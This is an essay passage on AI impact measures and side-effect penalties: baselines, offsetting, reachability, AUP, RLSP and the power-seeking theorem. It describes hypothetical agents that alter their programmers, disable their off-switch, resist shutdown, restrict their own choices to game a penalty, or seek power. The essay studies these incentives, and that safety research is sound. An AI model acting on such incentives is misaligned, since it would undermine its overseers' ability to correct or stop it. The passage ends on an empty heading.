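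Five of the eight penalties tested with the inaction baseline produced offsetting. Unreachability and the losses-only version of relative reachability, both without discounting, avoided it. An agent that has saved the vase can still break it later, so without discounting the agent has lost no options and has nothing to offset. Discounting brings offsetting back because the agent now needs some steps to reach a state with a broken vase. Counting gains also brings it back, because the agent can reach states with an intact vase that it could not have reached from the baseline. The eighth penalty, discounted attainable utility that counted only losses, avoided offsetting some of the time. The researchers suspect that training had not converged.

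Offsetting could do far more damage outside a gridworld. The Arbital wiki article *low impact* describes an AI whose task is to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The AI cures cancer and then acts to keep the world's annual death statistics where they would otherwise have been. It might also alter its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. Naiff and Goel add that reversing an old change can cause severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on that change.

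### Skipping only the last action

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove the incentive to offset. At every step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing from the current situation, so doing nothing is never penalised. The agent receives one penalty for taking the vase off the belt, when it collects the reward. From then on, the baseline includes the intact vase.

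With the stepwise inaction baseline, all the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tried passed both the Sushi and the Vase tests. In the experiments of Turner and colleagues, an AUP agent with the starting-state baseline blocked a pallet on its way to a person, and one with the inaction baseline put a rescued vase back on the belt. The agent with the stepwise baseline did neither. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because it penalises each action only once and does not penalise inaction.

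Comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its latest action can miss delayed harm. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is still whole, so the comparison shows little change. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

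Inaction rollouts address this. A rollout is a prediction of what will follow if the agent does nothing more, so it needs a model of how the world changes in the meantime. The program makes one prediction from the state after the agent's action and another from the baseline state, then compares the two. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over the whole future:

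RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ · V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state k steps into the rollout, and V is any of the values the penalty compares. For the falling vase, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it has broken, and suppose the fall takes two steps. If the agent holds on to the vase, the average is 1. If it lets go, V is 1 for only two steps, and with γ = 0.99 the average is 0.02. The agent is therefore penalised for a loss of 0.98 as soon as it lets go, before the vase breaks.

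Rollouts matter just as much for the off-switch. Turner and colleagues consider an agent whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and which will shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, a one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, because the agent could still have disabled the switch after one idle step. Comparing with an actual shutdown gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 for their default γ of 0.996.

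A rollout in which the agent takes one action and then does nothing can give a misleading forecast. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and then, in the rollout, cannot prepare to land. They suggest using the agent's current policy to predict what it would do next.

### The open door and the red light

In a July 2020 post, Krakovna identified a problem that rollouts do not solve. An agent must open the front door to go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

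The example of a car approaching a red light has the same structure. The car accelerates towards its destination and then travels at constant speed unless the agent brakes. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will run the light and hit a pedestrian, so the agent is penalised for the collision whether or not it later stops. At the light, the collision is already the default, so driving on incurs no penalty, while stopping would probably incur one for changing what was about to happen. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to brake because it compares the outcome with one in which the car never moved.

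An illustrative count shows the incentives in the open-door example. It includes only the vase, and breaking the vase is a deviation of 1. For the inaction baseline, the comparison is assumed to happen once, at the end of the trip.

| Baseline and type of penalty | Agent leaves the door open | Agent closes the door |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 1 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, all changes | 1 | 2 |

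If a penalty on all changes is combined with the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for endangering the vase and again for closing the door to save it.

Krakovna concluded that the stepwise baseline involves a tradeoff, because it removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt but also the incentive to close the front door. Whether the agent should undo an effect depends on whether the effect was the goal of its task, like saving the vase, or only a means to it, like opening the door to get to the shop. None of the three baselines contains this information.

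### Krakovna's repairs

Krakovna's preferred solution is to return to the inaction baseline and use the task reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work. Instead of rewarding the agent once for taking the vase off the belt, the designer rewards it at every step for which the vase is intact. If the reward per step is large enough, the agent loses more reward by putting the vase back than it avoids in penalties. Krakovna argues that this is a fair demand of designers, because they can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but they should be able to describe what it is supposed to achieve.

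If such a reward is impractical and rewards are rare, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives one. Once the agent is rewarded for the rescue, it is compared with a world in which it does nothing from then on and the vase stays safe. The shopper receives no reward until it reaches the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door. This version needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed harm.

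The inaction baseline also has a practical drawback. Computing it requires the number of steps since the start, whereas standard reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant. Krakovna proposes drawing one baseline state at random from the inaction rollout, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the outcome of the agent's whole policy with that of inaction. The second option requires a complete model of the environment.

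Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the completed state. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects that occur after the task is complete. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to resist being switched off. The objection about switching off seems weaker to me against the restarting baseline, which doesn't need continuing rewards, but the lack of a distinct moment of completion is a problem for both approaches.

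They propose using a causal graph instead, showing which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever reaching its goal causes and would be free to undo everything else. This works for the vase and the door, but it requires both the graph and a well-defined goal, and Lindner and colleagues regard offsetting as unsolved. Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent plans over a short window and compares the result with inaction from the start of that window. The agent would close a door it had just opened but would not undo changes that people had adapted to long ago.

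### Paying to restrict one's own choices

In the comments on Krakovna's post, Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, so the agent will give up reward now to restrict its own choices later.

For example, suppose a robot has to walk eight squares in a straight line to a blue button. Its penalty is AUP without the normalisation, and the only auxiliary goal is to press a red button three squares south of the midpoint of the route. With γ = 0.9, this goal is worth 0.9ⁿ when the robot is n steps from the red button. The robot starts seven steps away, comes within three, and ends seven away again. Each step changes the value of the auxiliary goal relative to standing still, and the penalties add up to 0.50.

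Now suppose that the robot can first disable its own ability to move south for 12 turns. The quickest way to the red button then takes 15 turns instead of seven: four to walk to the midpoint, eight to wait there and three to go south. The robot incurs a penalty of 0.27 for this loss. But its walk no longer incurs any penalty, because wherever it stands along the route, it would have to wait for the restriction to end before it could reach the button. Restricting itself therefore reduces the robot's total penalty by almost half, even though its route never goes south and its effect on everything else stays the same.

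The incentive arises because the penalty counts the agent's own abilities, which the agent can change. Restarting the comparison at every step is not the cause, and Armstrong later extended the argument to the other two baselines. A designer can restore formal consistency by treating the restriction as part of the environment, but the robot will still do better by using the restriction.

### When doing nothing is dangerous or unpredictable

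All of this assumes that inaction is harmless. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving on such a road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. The inaction baseline has the same defect if the agent takes over a car that is already moving.

A better default would be to follow the road, but Krakovna and colleagues say this is hard to define without referring to the task. Turner, commenting on the 2020 post, suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related reference value that Kosoy proposed in 2021, which is the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. All three suggestions make the default safer by adding information about competent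 behaviour.

Unpredictable environments cause a different problem. In a chaotic system, a small movement now may change the weather later, so the world in which the agent acted will differ greatly from the world in which it did not. Lindner and colleagues expect a strongly penalised agent to do nothing in such an environment and a weakly penalised one to cause real damage. They recommend Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories.

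*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* favours the opposite approach. In its example, a person has a 10% chance of walking into a room and knocking over a vase. The agent should let the person do so in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. This requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion, which the paper offers no way to establish outside a simulator. Averaging over the possibilities removes the noise, but also the information about whether the vase would have survived.

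### Harm by omission

Adam Shimi, another commenter on the 2020 post, noticed that the default outcome is sometimes what should happen and sometimes a bad one, such as a pedestrian's death. He asked whether an impact measure should include a judgement of the baseline itself. Krakovna answered that the baseline represents only what happens by default and is there to filter out effects the agent did not cause. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the intuition that it is came partly from the phrase "killing someone by not doing something", since "killing" already implies responsibility.

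The agent therefore incurs no penalty for a death it could have prevented. Suppose a delivery robot passes a person who will drown unless it throws a rope. In the baseline the person drowns, so the robot incurs no penalty for going on its way. If it throws the rope, a losses-only penalty need not apply to the person's survival. A penalty on all changes, however, is about as large for the rescue as for drowning someone who would otherwise have lived.

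The distinction between causing a death and allowing one also depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the pedestrian's death counts against the agent when it accelerates but becomes part of the default a moment later. Under the inaction baseline, everything the agent has set in motion continues to count against it. Even "never acted" is ambiguous. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present but idle, while Armstrong and Levinstein use an agent that nobody ever switched on. If a hospital has replaced its night nurse with a robot and a patient dies while the robot stands idle, the death counts as a loss only under the second baseline, in which the hospital never switched the robot on and kept its nurse.

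The outcome of Holtman's choice between one human, P pigeons and C cats also depends on the baseline. If the vehicle is already rolling towards the human, the human dies under the no-op. Under the stepwise baseline, hitting the human is therefore not penalised at that moment, but swerving into a single pigeon is, however carefully the designer has weighted the lives.

The reply to this criticism is that penalising omissions would lead the agent to interfere again. In a count of options, a diner eating sushi and a person drowning are both irreversible changes that the agent could have stopped, so a baseline must treat them alike unless it has information about what people value. The starting state gives the agent a reason to prevent both, while the inaction baselines give it no reason to prevent either. Shimi suggested comparing each possible outcome with the current state, so that a death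 would count for more than braking. Turner asked in reply, "how do you know what should happen?", and said that such an agent would have a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because it is on now and could stay on.

This is a good defence of a delivery robot that leaves people alone, since designers who want it to rescue people can make rescue part of its task. It is much less convincing for a robot nurse or driver, because most of the potential harm comes from failing to act.

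Other definitions of harm give inaction no special status. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two possible actions and counts a person as harmed if the action with better average results leaves them worse off than the other would have. Withholding a treatment can therefore be a harm, even if withholding it is better for most patients. But to apply this definition, the designer needs a score for how well each person fares, and a penalty on lost options is supposed to work without one.

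## The view that option counts can be corrected by learned weights

Krakovna thinks a penalty on lost options needs far less information about human values than a list of harms does, but probably still needs some.

Designers usually deal with side effects by revising the reward function each time the agent does something they dislike. But they can't foresee every hazard, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* points out that more capable systems will be better at finding gaps in the reward function. An option count doesn't require designers to list hazards, because the agent computes it while learning how its environment works. The count also reflects the size of an effect. A robot cook that breaks an egg loses only the options that involve that egg, while one that sets the kitchen on fire loses nearly everything it could have done there. Larger harms usually close more options,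 so the count should rank many harms in roughly the right order before anyone has expressed a preference.

Krakovna and colleagues proposed using human feedback to learn weights for states, which could correct the order where option counts get it wrong. In the July 2020 exchange, Krakovna applied this idea to Holtman's example, suggesting that states in which the pigeons or the cats are alive could have their own weights, as could auxiliary goals. She thought it plausible that agents could learn the semantic structure this requires through unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data.

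She wanted impact measures to use as little semantic structure as possible, but thought it unlikely that they could do without it altogether. In her 2021 interview on AXRP, she agreed with the researcher Rohin Shah that a useful value-agnostic measure is probably impossible. She mentioned Armstrong's example of a spilled bucket of water, which matters only if people care about that particular water.

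Krakovna said that preferences could enter through the description of the state as well as through the weights. The description should be as coarse as possible while still including every difference that people care about. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, it has to include colour but can leave out the positions of molecules. Krakovna hoped that a household robot would form suitable features while learning its chores, but she was unsure whether the measure would then also need weights.

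### One human and two pigeons

A small calculation can test the claim about larger harms. It is an invented illustration and does not come from the literature.

A world contains one human and two pigeons. The state description distinguishes 9 conditions for the living human and 4 for each living pigeon, plus death for each of them, which gives 10 × 5 × 5 = 250 states. Death is irreversible, but the agent can otherwise bring about every combination. There is no discounting.

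If the agent kills the human, only the 25 states with a dead human remain reachable, so it loses 225 states, or 90%. If it kills both pigeons, only 10 states remain, so it loses 96%. An agent that minimises lost options will kill the human to spare the pigeons, even though the description includes more than twice as many conditions for a living human as for a living pigeon.

If every state in which the human is alive has a weight of w, and every other state has a weight of 1, the penalty for killing the human is 225w. Killing both pigeons removes 216 states with a living human and 24 with a dead one, so the penalty is 216w + 24. The penalty for killing the human is larger only if 9w exceeds 24, so w must exceed about 2.67.

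| Weight w | Share of total weight lost by killing the human | Share lost by killing both pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 96% |

The weight does reverse the order, but only by a small margin. Killing the pigeons removes 24 of every 25 states whether the human is alive or dead, so it removes 96% of the weighted total for any w. Killing the human can't remove more than 100%, so however large the designer makes w, the penalty for the human's death is never more than about 4% above the penalty for two dead pigeons. Someone who thinks a human life is worth a thousand pigeons can't express this by giving more weight to the states with a living human.

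The order also depends on how finely the description divides each creature. If it distinguished 25 living conditions for the human instead of 9, killing the human would lose 96.2% of the states, and the unweighted count would already rank it as worse. If it distinguished only 2 living conditions for each pigeon, killing both would lose 88.9%, less than the 90% lost by killing the human. Adding pigeons raises the w needed to rank killing the human as worse. With three pigeons at 4 living conditions each, w must exceed about 13.8, and with ten it must exceed a million.

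Krakovna's rule for choosing the description would probably help, since people care about more differences in a person's life than in a pigeon's. But the number of differences someone notices in a thing is a poor guide to how much they care about it. A pottery collector may distinguish fifty kinds of glaze on a vase but only two conditions of a cat, hungry and fed, and still save the cat from a fire before the vase.

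Weights on goals work much better here than weights on states. Suppose there is one auxiliary goal for each creature, which gives the same fixed reward as long as that creature is alive. If the human's goal has a weight of 1,000 and each pigeon's has a weight of 1, the penalty for killing the human is 500 times the penalty for killing both pigeons. The number of conditions a creature can be in while alive no longer affects the penalty. Holtman asked whether constants in a loss-of-options penalty can express a rate of exchange between lives, and these weights can. But the rate comes entirely from the weights and the choice of goals. The option count adds a default for the vases, sockets and walls to which nobody has assigned a weight.

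### Weights from human feedback

The most direct way to find the weights is to ask people which losses they would prefer. If they would rather lose two pigeons than one human, the weight on the human's goal should be more than twice the weight on a pigeon's. Repeating the question with ten, a hundred and a thousand pigeons narrows the range of possible weights. A handful of answers could settle the relative weights for a few kinds of animal, provided someone knows to ask about those animals and the answers do not change with the circumstances.

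Researchers have also used feedback to prevent side effects directly. According to Krakovna and colleagues, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) let an agent change certain features of its environment freely and gave it a criterion for when to ask a supervisor about changing others. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that a method using explicit and implicit feedback reduced side effects, including those the agent could not wholly avoid, in four simulated domains.

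If feedback can teach an agent to avoid side effects, the option count may be unnecessary. Krakovna and colleagues reply that nobody knows how well an agent can learn a general rule of caution from human oversight. They expect this to depend on how varied the situations are in which people correct the agent and how well it generalises from those corrections, both of which are difficult to measure. They expect a built-in penalty to be more reliable, and suggest combining it with feedback so that people need to give less. This seems right for the first accident of its kind, since the penalty would still apply to an agent that smashed an aquarium without ever having received feedback about aquariums, because smashing it removes options.

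### Preferences read from the state of the world

Krakovna's example of learning without explicit human input was Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the observation that people have usually lived in an environment and arranged it to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a busy room, the people who use the room have probably been walking round it.

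The method assumes that a person, Alice, has been acting for some number of steps and has left the world in the state s₀, which the robot observes. Her unknown reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, such as the number of broken vases:

r(s) = θ · f(s)

Here f(s) lists the features and θ lists their weights. Alice is assumed to choose nearly at random between actions of similar value, and nearly always to take the best action when it is much better than the rest. For any θ, this gives a probability for each history of states and actions. The probability of ending up in the observed state is the sum over all histories that lead there:

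p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

RLSP searches for the θ that maximises this probability. For each possible history, it computes the change in θ that would make that history more likely. It then averages these changes, giving more weight to histories that are more probable under the current θ, and moves θ in the resulting direction.

An intact vase can be evidence that Alice cares about it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has crossed the room ten times, and that each crossing had a 30% chance of breaking the vase if she didn't care about it and a 1% chance if she did. The probability of the vase surviving all ten crossings would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, if she didn't care and 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, if she did. Its survival therefore favours the view that she cares by about 32 to 1. If Alice never walks near the vase, it survives either way and the robot learns nothing about whether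 she cares.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability in several gridworlds. In each one, the robot's task reward omitted something Alice wanted, and RLSP added its inferred reward to the task reward.

| World | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the robot's shortest route | avoids the vase | avoids the vase |
| A toy train runs round the room and breaks if the robot steps on it | avoids the train | avoids the train |
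| Apples hang on trees, some are already in a basket, and the robot has no stated task | does nothing | harvests apples |
| A train needs a battery, but the robot's reward mentions only a door | lets the train stop | delivers the battery |
| A vase stands on the robot's route but far from Alice's | avoids the vase | breaks the vase |

The battery world is the best evidence for learned weights. Using up a battery is irreversible, so a plain option count treats it as damage. RLSP inferred Alice's preference for a running train from a state in which one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, because the two preferences were hard to tell apart from the observed state. That mistake did no harm in this world, but it might in one where somebody was saving the last battery for a smoke alarm.

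The option count protects the far-away vase without any evidence about Alice, but RLSP can infer a preference only if she had a chance to do damage and didn't. The robot using RLSP did avoid the vase when it did not know where Alice had started and considered every possible starting point, because some of the routes she might have taken went past the vase.

RLSP's inferences also depend on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If the robot overestimates this, RLSP still infers correctly what to leave alone, because a vase that has survived longer is better evidence that somebody protects it. But RLSP becomes worse at inferring tasks. For example, if the robot assumes Alice has had 100 steps to collect apples, it will treat finding only two in the basket as evidence that she doesn't much want them.

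Krakovna and colleagues criticise RLSP for depending on a given list of features, and expect it to interfere with other people because it uses the starting state as its reference. The toy train example partly answers the concern about interference. A simple penalty on feature changes made the robot break the train immediately to stop it moving, but RLSP put no weight on the train's position. The concern still seems fair for changes that have not happened yet, since RLSP may infer from an uneaten dish of sushi that people want to keep it.

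Holtman's example would be harder for RLSP than any of these worlds. To infer how people weigh a human life against the lives of P pigeons, the robot would need to see traces of past choices between them. Such choices are rare and leave little evidence. A square full of living pigeons may mean that people value pigeons, or only that nobody has bothered to remove them. Shah and colleagues give a related example. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but it does so in spite of human action, so RLSP would not infer that they want it.

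### The deep-learning successor

RLSP enumerates every possible history and requires an exact model of the environment, which restricts it to small worlds. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the enumeration with sampling. Its method, Deep RLSP, trains one neural network to predict which action came just before a given state, and another to predict the state before that action. Running them alternately from the observed state produces a plausible past. The program then simulates forwards from the start of that past, using its current estimate of the reward, and compares the features of the two histories. If the vase is intact in the backward history but the forward simulation breaks it, the program lowers the reward for broken vases.

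The researchers tested this on moving bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained an agent on the true reward, took 1, 10 or 50 snapshots of it in action, and gave Deep RLSP only the snapshots. For a two-legged "cheetah" running forwards, the policy learned from one snapshot earned about 35% of the original agent's reward, and the policy learned from ten earned about 52%. The cheetah could also learn from one snapshot to balance on its front leg, though it sometimes fell over.

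A much simpler method, which rewards the agent for staying similar to the snapshots, did surprisingly well on simple tasks. For running backwards from one snapshot, it earned 93% of the original reward, compared with 43% for Deep RLSP. But it failed on balancing a pendulum and on the cheetah's more complex skills. The simple tasks therefore give little support for reconstructing the past, though the pendulum task gives more.

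These results show that one state can contain a lot of information about a goal, but the goals belonged to trained agents, not people, and the MuJoCo tests did not measure side effects. In the earlier gridworlds, Deep RLSP reproduced the desired behaviour wherever RLSP had, but the researchers had to supply the features by hand. A door in a gridworld is just a particular square with nothing to distinguish it, so a network that looks for patterns has no basis for singling it out.

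This bears on Krakovna's hope for unsupervised learning. Lindner and colleagues explain that a single state has too little information to show which features matter. A network that learned its own features from that state could simply reward being in exactly that state. They therefore learn the features separately, from unlabelled experience, and use the observed state only to weight them. An unsupervised learner could probably tell people from pigeons, because they look and behave so differently. That would give the agent the categories Holtman's example needs, but the relative weights of people and pigeons would still have to come from evidence about what people want.

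In practice, Deep RLSP also needs a simulator, and the researchers found the backward-looking networks hard to train well. The method assumes that a single person produced the observed state, but a real street results from many people acting under constraints that others impose on them. Even one person's room may not show how tidy they would like it to be. Bob's room, for example, may be messy because he has no time to clean it.

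### Weights as the chances of future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the weights a more definite meaning. Krakovna and her co-authors argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. If it breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent's bonus for keeping future tasks achievable is an auxiliary reward, which it receives on top of its task reward:

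r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, which is to reach a particular goal state. V_i(s) is the reachability of that goal state from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, which treats the discount factor γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step. As before, β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current task.

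If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the formula reduces to a reward for reversibility. If every state is an equally likely goal, it rewards the agent for the average reachability of all states. To remove the incentive to interfere, the method adds a comparison with an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both try to reach the goal state, and the real agent earns its reward only when both have arrived:

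V_i(s, s′) = E[ γ^max(N, N′) ]

Here s′ is the second agent's state, and N and N′ are the numbers of steps the real agent and the second agent need to reach the goal. Suppose γ = 0.99, the real agent needs 3 steps and the second agent needs 5. The real agent earns 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, and gains nothing from needing fewer steps. If the second agent can never reach the goal because the diner has eaten the sushi, neither agent earns any reward for the task, and the real agent has no reason to take the dish. In a deterministic environment, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

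The experiments counted side effects per episode in four gridworlds. The Vase world here has a vase on the shortest route, and Box is the world with the box and the corner. In the two Soko-coin worlds, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places it can't retrieve them from.

| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
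| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so an agent rewarded for reversibility has no further incentive to preserve it after picking one up. The exact future-tasks agent kept the boxes movable. The neural network version estimates how reachable each goal is instead of storing a value for every pair of states. It could handle the largest world but still left about one in three boxes stuck.

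The researchers chose the largest β that still let the agent earn its full task reward, or at least 90% of it with the neural network. This improves on the earlier Box test, which used a hidden score to tune the penalty. A designer could follow the same procedure without knowing which side effects to look for, but only in an environment where it is safe to try different values of β.

However, none of these experiments tested learned weights. Every state was an equally likely goal, and the paper leaves learning F from human feedback to future work. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) gives some idea of what a more informative set of tasks could do. In one example, a robot must clear a white block out of the way before placing another block. A short-sighted planner puts the white block on the blue region and has to move it again for the next task. The anticipatory planner, which estimates the expected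 effort of future tasks, takes it straight to the white region with slightly more effort.

A task's likelihood also differs from its importance. People may ask a household robot to fetch the newspaper a thousand times for every time they ask it to call an ambulance, but they would much rather it lost the first ability than the second. On AXRP, Krakovna allowed for weights based on either likelihood or importance to humans. Holtman's example clearly requires weights based on importance. Krakovna also explained on AXRP that side effects would not matter in an environment nobody would use again. Taken literally, this means that killing a pedestrian is bad only because some later task might need the pedestrian alive. Weights can make the penalty as large as anyone likes, but the reason for making it large has to come from outside the theory.

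### Holtman's objection about hidden human input

Holtman replied to Krakovna that even if the agent learns the measure, somebody still has to link it to human judgement by hand, by writing a rule into the reward function that determines what counts as bad impact. He gave the example of a button that the agent's owner presses to show dislike. The button is a single bit in the reward function, but the owner decides when to press it using everything they know about people, cats and pigeons, so Holtman regarded the resulting measure as incredibly rich in semantic structure. He thought the same of a rule against departing too far from the current state of the world. Such a rule contains little information in a toy world, but in the real world it reflects everything that people have arranged.

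The objection applies to each method above. Human feedback is another form of Holtman's button. RLSP assumes that Alice usually acts in her own interest, and its first version also needed a list of features. The future-tasks method needs a set of tasks and their probabilities, and even treating all states as equally likely goals is a choice. A language model that scored outcomes in place of the human would still bring in human judgement through its training text.

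But Krakovna had claimed only that the agent could learn some semantic structure without explicit human input, and the objection does not refute this. A designer cares about how much somebody has to write down. In the gridworlds, the same assumption about Alice protected the vase and the train and got the battery delivered, with no separate rule for any of them. Holtman concluded that his and Krakovna's intuitions might be more similar than the earlier comments had suggested, and that they might be using "semantic structure" in different senses.

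A harder problem is that button presses are an imperfect record of harm. The owner of a delivery robot can press the button only for harm they notice, and often only after it has happened. If the robot has never been near a pedestrian, it has no presses about hitting one to learn from. An option count can penalise the first collision before it happens, because the agent only has to predict that the pedestrian's death will close off states. The count and the feedback therefore make up for different failings, which is a good argument for using both.

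If designers have to learn human preferences anyway, they could try to learn all of an agent's values and drop the impact measure. Krakovna was not certain that this would be harder. On AXRP, she suggested that a separate term for low impact, even one that includes learned preferences, might make the reward function easier to interpret. If a human life and a pigeon's life each had a weight, a designer could check the ratio before letting the vehicle onto the road. This only helps if the weights are attached to things a person can recognise, which is much less likely if a neural network has learned the features.

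## The view that limiting the agent's own power comes first

Alex Turner answered Holtman's example of the human, the pigeons and the cats by separating two goals for an impact measure. One is to stop advanced AI systems from seeking catastrophic amounts of power. The other is to discourage ordinary damage, such as breaking vases or running over ten cats instead of two pigeons. Turner mostly thinks about power, because he considers it a lost cause to prevent ordinary damage by a superhuman agent that still seeks power. He also said that a clean solution to the power problem, if one exists, will not need semantic structure.

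Turner ranks power first because of how much people could lose. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, he said that if people deployed a single dominant AI system, the biggest loss would come from the system taking power from them, and broken vases would matter much less. Under Goodhart's law, optimising a stand-in for a goal leads to worse results on the goal itself. Turner thought this explained why an agent with a slightly wrong goal would do somewhat badly, but not why everyone would die. He thinks power-seeking is a large part of the missing explanation.

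### Why random goals might detect power

Turner thinks a measure can do without semantic structure here because power helps with almost any goal. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, his 2018 post proposing AUP, compares narrow acts with sweeping ones. An agent that makes one paperclip can still use its remaining energy for nearly anything else, but an agent that turns the planet into paperclips cannot. Similarly, improving an algorithm for a single task makes an agent better at that task, while inventing a widely applicable optimisation algorithm makes it better at almost everything. A designer can detect the general-purpose algorithm without knowing which goals matter, because it changes the agent's ability to achieve nearly all of them. Turner suspected that AUP works through a "common utility achievement currency of power" and that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters.

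This argument does not apply to ordinary damage. If a designer picks ten goals at random from everything a household robot might be asked to do, a broken vase may affect none of them, but a second robot arm would probably affect all ten.

In the 2020 exchange, Turner conceded that a full solution for ordinary damage would need semantic structure. Some choices, such as between pigeons and cats, depend on what people value. Other effects, such as a broken vase on the other side of the planet, are too far away to change the agent's calculations of what it could achieve. With AUP's default discount factor of 0.996, a reward of 1 that the agent needs 1,000 steps to reach is worth 0.018 now, and one that takes 10,000 steps is worth almost nothing. A factory agent could therefore poison crops abroad without any noticeable loss of its own options. Turner still expected AUP to prevent much of the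 ordinary damage, and cited his experiments in the larger game world SafeLife.

Randomly chosen goals still have to be expressed in some format. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that a gas can be described by its temperature and pressure or by the position of every molecule, and that goals about individual molecules would make a poor test of side effects. Turner replied that the auxiliary goals should use the same format as the agent's task reward, which probably divides the world into objects. This seems a reasonable answer for a household robot. It also means that the designer's choice of format determines which differences the measure counts, before any goals are drawn.

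### The power-seeking theorem

When Turner wrote the first AUP paper, he could not formally explain why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about. He told AXRP that he wrote a second paper to find out. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

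POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward under R that the agent could collect from state s, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

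The paper's example has two rooms and a shutdown state. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of two places or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one place but has to leave the other as soon as it arrives. It can never leave the shutdown state. If every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 0.5 and each place in the right-hand room has 0.67. The place in the left-hand room where the agent can stay has a POWER of 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

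The theorem compares two actions, a and a′, in a finite environment whose state the agent can fully observe. For each policy, consider how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. The theorem has two conditions:

- After swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every pattern of visits available after a′ is also available after a. The region beyond a thus contains a copy of the region beyond a′.
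- The agent can't enter either region by any other action.

If both conditions hold, then for every discount factor, a is optimal for at least as many reward functions as a′, and it leads to at least as much POWER. Here "at least as many" refers to all the variants of a probability distribution over a finite number of reward functions, where each variant reassigns the same rewards to different states. For any such distribution, at least as many variants make a more likely to be optimal than a′ as make a′ more likely to be optimal than a.

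The first condition is strict because the copy has to be exact. A second result in the paper is easier to apply. It concerns agents that care only about their average reward in the long run, so only the final states or repeating cycles matter. Turner's post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example. An agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. All three endings are permanent. Suppose their rewards are 3, 2 and 1, in any of the six possible orders. Candy has the highest reward in two of them, so a sufficiently patient agent waits in the other four. If candy is replaced by being switched off, the agent stays on in four of the six cases.

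An optimal agent doesn't always take the more powerful position. On AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one, and who could spend a turn upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade adds a little power but wastes time for most destinations.

A penalty on power doesn't depend on the theorem's full result. POWER is an average of attainable values, so an action that raises it must raise the attainable value of some goals, and the rise will show up in a large enough random sample of goals from the same distribution. The theorem adds a reason for concern about such actions, since many agents would benefit from taking them.

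### Thorstad's criticisms

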